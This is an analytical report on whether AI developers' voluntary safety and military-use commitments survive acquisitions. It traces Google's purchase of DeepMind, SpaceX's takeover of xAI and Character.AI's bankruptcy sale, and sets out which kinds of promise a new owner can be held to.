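# Whether safety and efficiency promises survive when an AI developer is acquired

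## What is promised, and what changes when an AI developer is sold

Companies that build advanced AI systems publicly promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, fund safety research and, in some cases, stop work on a system whose risks they cannot contain. Keeping these promises usually depends on particular people, such as the chief executive who agreed to them, a board that can delay a launch, and a team with a budget. An acquisition, which gives one company control of another or of its staff and technology, can take these decisions away from them. The new owner may never have made similar promises, and it may have told its own investors how much the combined business will save or earn.

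People who follow these deals disagree about what happens to promises after a sale. Some expect them to lapse as soon as the buyer takes control. Others think a rich owner can protect safety work that a struggling start-up would have to cut. Still others think the buyer's character hardly matters, because only promises that an outsider can enforce outlast a sale. Part of the disagreement arises because "promise", "sale", "efficiency" and "survive" each have several meanings.

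### What developers have promised

In 2023 a group of AI companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. They promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find faults. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to encourage outsiders to report faults. The remaining commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish the abilities and limits of each significant new model, research harms to society such as bias, and build systems that help with problems like climate change and cancer.

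The companies meant these commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Commitments about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the most advanced one the company has already produced. If a buyer takes over such a commitment and already owns a more powerful model, the acquired laboratory's next system may not be covered, even though nobody has withdrawn the commitment.

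Sixteen companies, including xAI and Inflection AI, agreed to a more demanding set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives the full text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. They could change their approach if they announced the change and gave reasons.

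Neither text contains anything about a change of owner.

The documents that came out of Seoul go by the name of frontier safety frameworks: published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twenty companies had by then promised a framework and twelve had published one. METR sorted the contents into nine elements:

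- capability thresholds, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon;
- security for model weights;
- safeguards on released models;
- conditions for halting a release;
- conditions for halting development;
- testing that draws out a model's full abilities;
- a timetable for tests;
- internal and external oversight;
- a procedure for updating the policy.

All twelve frameworks addressed safeguards, oversight and updating, but only eight, not including xAI's, had conditions for halting development. xAI's framework also outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so a later owner would break few promises by dropping them.

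Newer pledges are also voluntary. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It centres on internal controls and independent audits, and Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its legal weight fairly well. One signatory, xAI, had already been sold, so its promise, at least, was made under the new owner. In December several developers added ten "Dumfries House Principles". *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes them as a framework for human-centred development.

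### Four kinds of deal

The simplest deal is the purchase of the whole company, as when Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind. SpaceX bought xAI this way in February 2026, through a share swap that was to give investors 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share (Verdict, *Elon Musk announces SpaceX's acquisition of AI startup xAI*). Five months later xAI took the name SpaceXAI (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In August, SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of the coding start-up Cursor (Moon 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The buyer of a whole company gets everything, including the debts, lawsuits and contracts. Under the American rule, a buyer in a share purchase or merger takes on the target's liabilities (Long 2023, *Asset Sales Under Texas Law*). But a voluntary commitment is not normally a liability, since the company owes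 it to nobody in particular. It carries over only as a company practice.

In a purchase of assets, the buyer chooses which assets to take, such as the models and software, and leaves the company with the seller. The seller's obligations generally stay with the company too. West, in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*, lists four exceptions, under which a court may treat the buyer as a successor, meaning someone who takes over another's legal duties: the buyer expressly or implicitly agreed to assume the obligations; the deal was effectively a merger; the buyer merely continues the old company; or the parties used the sale to fraudulently avoid liabilities. States differ a good deal. Texas has abolished the merger and continuation exceptions by statute, while a New York appeal court recently let a landlord pursue two firms that had bought the assets of a bootmaker's American arm without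 taking on its lease.

A licence-and-hire deal transfers even less on paper. The buyer licenses a developer's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. In August 2024 Google struck a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and both founders left for Google. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes the general counsel, suddenly interim chief executive, facing about 100 employees at a staff retreat days later. Google's rights to the technology were non-exclusive, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, which groups the deal with Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. Character.AI kept its name and its users, and all its promises to them still stood, but it had lost much of its ability to carry them out.

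The same company, Character.AI, is now being sold in bankruptcy. It filed for protection from its creditors in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and announced two sales in December. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* identifies the app's buyer as Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund; Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence. A Delaware court is to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to close them around the end of the month, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

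American bankruptcy law lets a court approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property, which appeals to buyers. Disney insisted on the bankruptcy route, according to court filings described in Mathur's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. The arrangement is meant to separate the technology and staff that Disney wants from Character.AI's legal risks. But a buyer's right to use business data may still depend on privacy policies, contracts and regulation, as Jimerson Firm's *Free and Clear Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation* (2026) points out.

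If the judge agrees, the developer will be split up. The November contract for the platform covered the apps, the AI models and their parameters, the chats and the records of users' consent, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). Disney's licence covers parts of the technology and safety systems, and Disney has agreed to hire at least 60 people, most of the remaining workforce, as Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* reports.

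### Who could enforce a promise

Some promises bind a new owner much more tightly than others, and a rough ranking follows from asking who could go to court over a breach. From weakest to strongest:

1. A press statement. Outsiders can rarely enforce one, unless it misleads people badly enough to break consumer law. Character.AI's announcement that its deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", which Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* quotes, belongs here. So, more or less, do the White House and Seoul pledges.
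2. A company policy, such as a frontier safety framework or a privacy policy. Managers and the board apply it, and they can also rewrite it. Character.AI's privacy policy contained the line "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", which IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reproduces. The policy also allowed the company to disclose chats in connection with a sale of the business, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported.
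3. A term of the sale. Buyer and seller can hold each other to it, and in bankruptcy so can the court. Under the terms that Character.AI announced, no account of a user under 18 passes to Smirks and Pangs.
4. A contract with a customer. The customer can sue, but can also waive the promise or press for its removal. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, officials reportedly threatened to cut the company off because it opposed the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.
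5. A regulator's order. The nearest AI example is an agreement: the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it restructured as a more conventional for-profit business. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* gives the details.
6. A statute. The state can enforce it against whoever owns the company. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

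The third rung is weaker than it looks, because the seller may have no business left after closing and little reason to sue. In Character.AI's case, a coalition of state attorneys general objected in November that the contract did not oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests. Exame found that the contract did include a declaration that the policies allowed the buyer to keep using the data for the same purposes as before. But this was the seller's assurance that it had the right to transfer the data, and it did not commit the buyer to protecting that data.

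Legislators can move a promise up the ranking without changing its wording. Under the Bankruptcy Code, as reproduced in Casemine's *11 U.S.C. § 363*, a company whose privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders can sell that data only if the sale fits the policy or a court approves it after appointing a privacy ombudsman. The rule covers only personal data, not promises to test models. Senate Bill 53 does something similar for safety frameworks, but the developer still writes the framework, so a new owner could probably publish a weaker one and still obey the law.

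### Three things called efficiency

Buyers justify acquisitions by promising efficiency, which can refer to three claims that need different evidence. The first two are synergies, gains that a buyer expects from combining two companies. A cost synergy is a saving, such as renting one data centre instead of two. A revenue synergy is extra income, such as from selling the developer's product to the buyer's existing customers. The third claim concerns technical efficiency, which is measured by how much computing power, energy or money is needed for a given AI result.

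Elon Musk's case for combining SpaceX and xAI relied heavily on technical benefits. Isidore (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*, reported Musk's estimate that within two to three years the cheapest way to generate AI computing power would be in space. Even if he is right, this may not be evidence of synergy, because SpaceX could have launched data centres for an independent xAI as a paying customer. Economists call a benefit merger-specific if it would not have happened without the merger, and cheap computing in orbit is not obviously merger-specific.

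The distinction between cost synergies and technical efficiency also matters for safety. A buyer that closes a safety team saves money, which is a genuine cost synergy, but it breaks a commitment and does not improve technical efficiency.

### What counts as survival

In the rest of this report, a promise survives a sale if the developer or its successor keeps doing the promised work at roughly the promised level, and someone still has the authority to insist on it. A promise that doesn't meet both conditions has failed in one of several ways, some of which are easier for an outsider to notice than others.

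Open withdrawal of a promise is the easiest change to see. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had not been acquired, so a promise that ends after a sale did not necessarily end because of it.

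Reinterpreting a promise attracts less attention. OpenAI's 2023 mission statement referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". A tax filing released in November 2025 omitted the word "safely", and the change went largely unreported until a scholar of nonprofits compared the forms. An owner can also underfund a promise. The Seoul signatories agreed to "sufficient resources" but named no figure, so a buyer could halve a safety team's budget without contradicting the text.

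A reorganisation can also remove the person responsible for keeping a promise. The November contract for Character.AI's platform required the buyer to hire only one person, the company's top lawyer, according to IBTimes UK. Whoever handled a given safety duty for the app may be working at Disney by January, while the policy describing that duty stays on the website.

This is why a written promise that remains in force is poor evidence that the promised work is being done, even when no sale has taken place. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Checking only whether the agreement still stood would not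 have revealed this. Dated test reports, staff numbers, computing budgets and launches that were held back are better evidence.

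## The case that promises lapse when control passes to the buyer

Some people expect safety promises to lapse after a sale because the new owner sets the budget, appoints the managers and decides which contracts to sign. Keeping a safety commitment depends on these decisions, so on this view a promise lasts only as long as it suits the new owner.

On this argument, a promise can lapse even if the buyer is honest. The executive who made the promise may have meant it, and then retired or handed the business to someone who never agreed to it.

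If this argument is right, promises also tend to fail at about the time they start to matter. Keeping a promise costs the owner whatever it could have earned by breaking it, and that cost grows with the value of the technology. Breaking it brings some bad publicity, some resignations and perhaps a lawsuit, which need not grow nearly as fast. An owner loses little revenue by forbidding military uses of a program that plays Atari games, but much more once armed forces want the technology and competitors are already selling them their own.

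The main evidence is the history of DeepMind. Its founders sold it to Google with unusual promises attached, then spent years trying unsuccessfully to make them binding.

### What Google agreed to in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Google bought the company in January 2014. Google has never disclosed the price, but reports range from a little over $500 million to about $650 million.

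The safety board became public through a leak. The Information, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported at the time that Google had beaten Facebook in the competition to buy DeepMind and had agreed to set up an ethics board to ensure that nobody abused the technology.

The other promise concerned military work. In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned in June, states that Google acquired the laboratory on an explicit promise never to use its AI for military or weapons purposes. Turner also reproduces an interview in which a journalist told Hassabis that the 2014 contract had contained such a ban. Hassabis defended the company's later choices and did not dispute that the ban had existed.

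Nobody has published the contract, so it is hard to tell whether the ban covered surveillance, whether it applied to all of Google's AI or only DeepMind's, and who could have sued over a breach. The published ban on surveillance dates from 2018, when Google issued its AI principles.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017) that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer was not the highest. He understood that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board" to oversee and advise the laboratory, but he added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

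Mallaby (2026) gives a fuller account in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind. He also reports that Facebook offered more money, but writes that Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to rank AI above virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could also credibly offer the computing power DeepMind needed. The board may therefore have been one of several attractions.

If Tallinn is even partly right, though, the sellers accepted a lower price in return for a promise, so the promise was something like a term of the sale. But hardly anyone was left to enforce it. The investors had been paid, the founders now worked for Google, and DeepMind could not realistically sue its only shareholder.

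### The board that met once

According to Mallaby, the safety board met only once, at SpaceX in August 2015. The guests included Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

A working board of this kind would have let informed outsiders see DeepMind's plans and object to them. This one failed because outsiders on it became involved in a rival laboratory. Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis believed that the two men had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to compete with it.

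The public knew none of this. When a reporter asked Hassabis about the board at a press conference in January 2016, he said that it had convened, that it was "progressing very well", and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still would not say who sat on it or what they discussed. A spokesperson told The Guardian that the company needed independent experts from outside AI, and that bringing them up to date took time.

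This episode is weaker evidence for the lapse view than it first appears. Google did let the board meet, and it was the guests who had the conflict of interest. The aftermath is stronger evidence. When the board stopped meeting, nobody outside had the standing to demand another meeting, and Google could leave the promise unfulfilled without withdrawing it.

In a rival account, DeepMind had much stronger protection. Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google* reported that both sides had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. The agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, placed any core AGI technology DeepMind might create under the control of an Ethics Board. A second source said all three founders were on that board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

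The claim about the agreement's legal force comes from one anonymous person. The founders went on to spend years negotiating for legal control of their most important technology, which they would have had little reason to do if they already firmly held it. The accounts could both be true if the agreement takes effect only when someone creates AGI. Until then, the board would have no say over products, budgets or customers, and people could disagree about whether AGI had arrived. That disagreement may come soon, since Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand".

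### The attempts to get free of Google

When Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis saw a chance to make DeepMind a separate Alphabet company, as Google's self-driving car project later became under the name Waymo. The negotiations went through several designs. Mallaby is the main source for the details.

One design was a nine-seat board with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. A majority needed five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a vote without persuading at least two people from outside its own group. If the two disagreed on a question such as whether to sell a dangerous system to an army, the independent members' votes would have decided it.

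Such a board only matters if it has legal power over the technology, which Google would have had to give up. In 2016 Google and DeepMind got as far as a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that lawyers later turn into a contract. Term sheets usually don't oblige anyone to complete the deal. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected, and DeepMind remained part of Google.

People familiar with the effort have described wider resistance among Alphabet's executives, including the finance chief, Ruth Porat. The executives argued that AI was too strategic to let go and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google. This is about as close as the history comes to direct evidence for the lapse view, because their reason for refusing independence was that the technology was valuable, and that reason grew stronger as DeepMind achieved more.

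The founders then prepared a plan to leave Google, for which Hoffman pledged $1 billion, and at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff that they intended to break away. A credible threat to leave would have given the founders leverage that no term sheet had given them, because DeepMind's main asset was its researchers, and many of them felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to the parent company.

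But the threat had limits, and the founders stayed. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted an independent laboratory between two and three years. People who resign also leave behind the models and the computers, and sometimes money. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payout from the sale.

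A second term sheet, in 2018, provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, roughly four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. Guaranteed funding would have dealt with the problem that made the walk-away plan so fragile, and would have stopped the owner from using the annual budget to discipline the laboratory. The guarantee depended on a final contract, which the two sides never concluded.

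In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which reproduces part of a news report about the call, adds that the founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Hassabis also announced that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

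DeepMind's founders first asked for a board that could outvote Google, but they ended up with one made up mostly of Google's managers. Money does not seem to have been the obstacle. DeepMind's British filings record more than $9.6 billion of operating spending over the five years to 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year. Google kept control while paying more per year than was proposed in the 2018 term sheet.

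### The end of a separate DeepMind

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google was behind in a business that had become very important to it. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Hassabis gained influence by taking charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, but the company he had led was no longer separate.

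The merger also made it less clear what the 2014 promises covered. A promise about DeepMind's technology was fairly clear while DeepMind had its own staff and programs, but much less so once the main product was Gemini, a family of models that the merged unit develops and Google sells through its cloud business. If the original ban covered only what DeepMind made, Google would not have had to repudiate it, because almost nothing clearly fell under it any more.

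The remaining safeguard was Hassabis's own position, which changed in August 2026 when he stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, would run the unit and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. Hassabis may well keep considerable informal authority, but Kavukcuoglu now makes the daily decisions and answers to Pichai, who had opposed independence.

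### How the weapons pledge ended

For several years after the sale, Google's public stance against military work became stricter. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google abandoned the project. It then published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

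In 2018, DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis and Legg also signed it personally.

A strict version of the lapse view is hard to reconcile with this period, because Google gave up a significant amount of money four years after it took control. Turner attributes the 2018 principles to pressure from employees. That suggests a more moderate version, in which an owner keeps a promise as long as skilled staff have enough leverage to deter the owner from breaking it.

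On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The blog post announcing the new version, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) recounts. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

Hassabis gave a longer defence in the interview that Turner reproduces, arguing that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win out. He maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying they had always centred on whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

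Turner replies that a case-by-case test cannot replace a list of forbidden uses. People commit in advance so that nobody can persuade them to change their minds later, when the benefits look large. This point about promises is hard to answer, whatever one thinks of military AI. Hassabis's argument may be a good reason to drop the old commitment, but it does not show that Google kept it.

### Military contracts since 2025

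In July 2025, five months after the change, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers Gemini to all defence personnel. In March 2026 Google added AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for the Pentagon's workforce of three million to use on unclassified systems.

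The contract that caused the most anger followed in April 2026. It lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse, arguing that Google couldn't know how the military used its models in secret.

The contract says both sides agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, reads this as an expression of disapproval, meaning that such use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

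The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems in a similar deal two months earlier. A Google spokesperson called the contract an extension of an existing agreement and said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

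EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the US Department of War (the Pentagon) listed Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Several employees left Google DeepMind in the autumn. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that they included the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori, who objected to current contracts rather than to a speculative AI apocalypse. Google said it follows a consistent process for reviewing such contracts, which includes compliance with its AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

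IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* points out that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets. Google's internal review also seems to have stopped at least one project. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its submission had been among the successful ones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records Bloomberg reviewed show the decision followed an ethics review. Turner, now a harsh critic of the company's leadership, counts this in its favour. He also points out that a review can only weigh uses Google knows about, and under a contract for any lawful purpose, Google is largely unaware of how its models are used.

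### How much one case can prove

The removal of the bans and the existence of the Pentagon contracts are on the public record, but for the independence talks, outsiders depend largely on people who took part. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and also drew on Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis. Having both accounts helps, but each man has a reputation to protect. Most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, and Turner warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. Separate reports agree that the founders sought autonomy and failed to get it, so the broad course of events is fairly secure, but individual clauses and sums in the term sheets are less certain.

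DeepMind is also an unusual case to generalise from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that he could not think of another small group that had set up a mechanism to oversee how its buyer used its inventions. Most sellers ask for much less. Broken promises also probably get more coverage than kept ones, because an owner that keeps a promise provokes no resignations and few articles.

It is unclear what an independent DeepMind would have done. Two developers that had not been acquired faced the same customer in February 2026 and chose differently. Anthropic insisted on contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and lost the work, while OpenAI signed. Independence evidently does not guarantee that a company will hold out, though both companies got or demanded firmer terms than Google did. With so few cases, the difference could as easily come from the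 people in charge as from ownership.

The lapse view also risks fitting any outcome, since whether Google keeps a promise or drops it, one can say that Google did what suited it. The view is useful only if it can predict when a promise will fail, and here its prediction about timing does reasonably well. Google refused independence when it came to see AI as strategic, merged the laboratories when a competitor overtook it, and dropped the weapons ban when it saw a global race. The bar on military work lasted about eleven years, a long time for a promise with no visible means of enforcement, but for most of that period Google had little to gain by breaking it.

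The failed designs might not have worked even if adopted. Hassabis spent years negotiating for a board that could overrule Google, but he now doubts that it would have done the right thing in a crisis.

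## The case that a large owner can protect safety and research

Hassabis now says that safety "isn't about governance structures". He thinks people who build powerful AI influence its use by earning the trust of the executives above them and taking part in those executives' decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, who sought independence for DeepMind alongside him and now runs Microsoft's AI work, has reached a similar conclusion. Their agreement is some evidence for this view because the two men have fallen out, but each has also built a career inside a very large company and has reason to favor that arrangement.

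In a large company, the argument goes, a trusted head of research hears about a product early, when changes are easy to make, and can object many times a year without starting a public fight. An outside board tends to hear about it after the company has spent the money and perhaps announced a date. Executives listen to a research head who has been right before and whom they would hate to lose. If this is right, Hassabis gave up less than it seemed when the independence talks failed.

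The other part of the case is that a large owner has more money. Safety tests and long research projects are expensive and may earn nothing for years, so a start-up that is short of cash has an obvious reason to cut them. Demis Hassabis gives a version of this argument for selling DeepMind to Google. In an interview published as Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he conceded that DeepMind had in some ways undersold itself in 2014, but said he sold because Google's computing power would speed up the work on AGI and on the scientific problems he wanted to solve with it.

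A laboratory with a rich owner also doesn't have to keep impressing new investors. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, made a related point to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. He argued that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without the best model because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications. If he is right, releasing a model late would harm Google less than it would harm OpenAI or Anthropic.

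One argument is that a company with billions of users has more reputation to lose from a disaster than a start-up with one product. This is plausible for harms that the public would notice and blame on Google, such as a wave of hacking using its model. It is much less plausible for the slow shrinking of a safety team, and Google dropped its weapons pledge despite the risk to its reputation.

### Who pays for DeepMind

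Google has covered large losses at DeepMind. The laboratory lost £470.2 million in 2018 and owed its owner £883 million, according to BNN Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reported that DeepMind lost another £476.6 million in 2019 and that, according to that year's accounts, an Alphabet subsidiary in Ireland waived a £1.1 billion loan and the interest on it. The waived loan was larger than both years' losses combined. Few outside investors would have written off that much for a laboratory with almost no customers.

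Most of the money went on staff and related costs, which rose from £398 million in 2018 to £468 million in 2019. DeepMind employed about 1,000 people by the end of 2020, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. Later staff numbers are hard to establish from the British company's accounts because other Alphabet companies directly employed the whole workforce by 2024, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year.

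The same accounts show a profit of £174 million for 2024, up from £113 million the year before. All £1,325 million of DeepMind's turnover was related-party revenue, meaning income from its owner or from companies under the same control, so the profit does not show that it now covers its own costs. Google used to cover the laboratory's costs by lending it money and forgiving the debt. It now pays fees for research, and the profit depends on the fees the group sets. Turnover fell by £202 million in 2024, but this is weak evidence of a cut in research, because the company's expenses also fell, which the directors attributed to smaller charges from other Alphabet companies.

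Google has assured DeepMind's directors in writing that it will support the company for at least twelve months from the date they approved the accounts, so that DeepMind can pay its creditors. The abandoned 2018 term sheet would have guaranteed funding for ten years. The twelve-month assurance is enough to satisfy an auditor, but it does not protect a research team, because Google could honour it while closing every safety project in the laboratory.

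Google has so far been far more generous than it was obliged to be, which supports the claim that a large owner can protect research. But Google decides whether that continues. The accounts show that donations and sponsorships to academic institutions fell from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024, a small sign of how easily discretionary spending can change.

### AlphaFold and the turn to Gemini

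AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is the best example of what Google's long-term funding produced. DeepMind began the project in 2018, four years after the sale. In 2020, the second version far outperformed the other entries in a blind test that compared predictions with structures laboratories had measured but not yet published. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. DeepMind put about 200 million predicted structures online, free for anyone to use. Hassabis credits Google with providing the resources and time that made the work possible.

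He may well be right. DeepMind was losing more than £450 million a year when it built the program, and a free database brings in no money directly. Google also doesn't seem to have hoarded the results. The public database stayed open, even though Alphabet hopes to profit from the science through Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun out in 2021.

In summer 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, and nearly a quarter had left the company, according to The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some now work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and others on systems built around Gemini.

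Scientists outside the company were fairly relaxed about the breakup of the AlphaFold team. John Moult, who co-founded the blind test, told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the decision was not surprising, because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear finish line and reached it. Outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of the work. Hard questions remain, such as how proteins change shape as they function, but DeepMind had not promised to answer all of them, so ending the project after it succeeded did not break a promise.

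The reason for the wider change fits less well with the view that a large owner protects research. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to pursue grand challenges, each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". Earlier in 2026 Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, had moved to Code Strike, a Google team that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in programming. Both then left for Anthropic. Their move to Code Strike indicates that commercial needs have probably influenced who works on what.

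Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023 both to pool talent and because Google did not have enough computing power for two separate projects at the frontier. DeepMind's owner is one of the richest companies in the world, but DeepMind's researchers still compete with the company's products for chips. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the merger as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". That claim is difficult to check because nobody knows what the two groups would have done apart.

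### Safety work under Google

Google DeepMind reviews its own projects through a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes as a longstanding internal group. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president Helen King co-chair it. As insiders, the reviewers know the technology and can step in early, but they work for the company whose projects they judge and are guided by AI principles that Google can rewrite, as it did in 2025.

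The published record is uneven. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the report on the model's safety risks, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. Eighteen months later Google handled a more powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, quite differently.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September. Google at first withheld it from the public because hackers might misuse it, and gave it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also gave the US government early access and said it would gather the testers' comments before a wider release. Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to everyone on 13 October, ending the public restriction after thirteen days.

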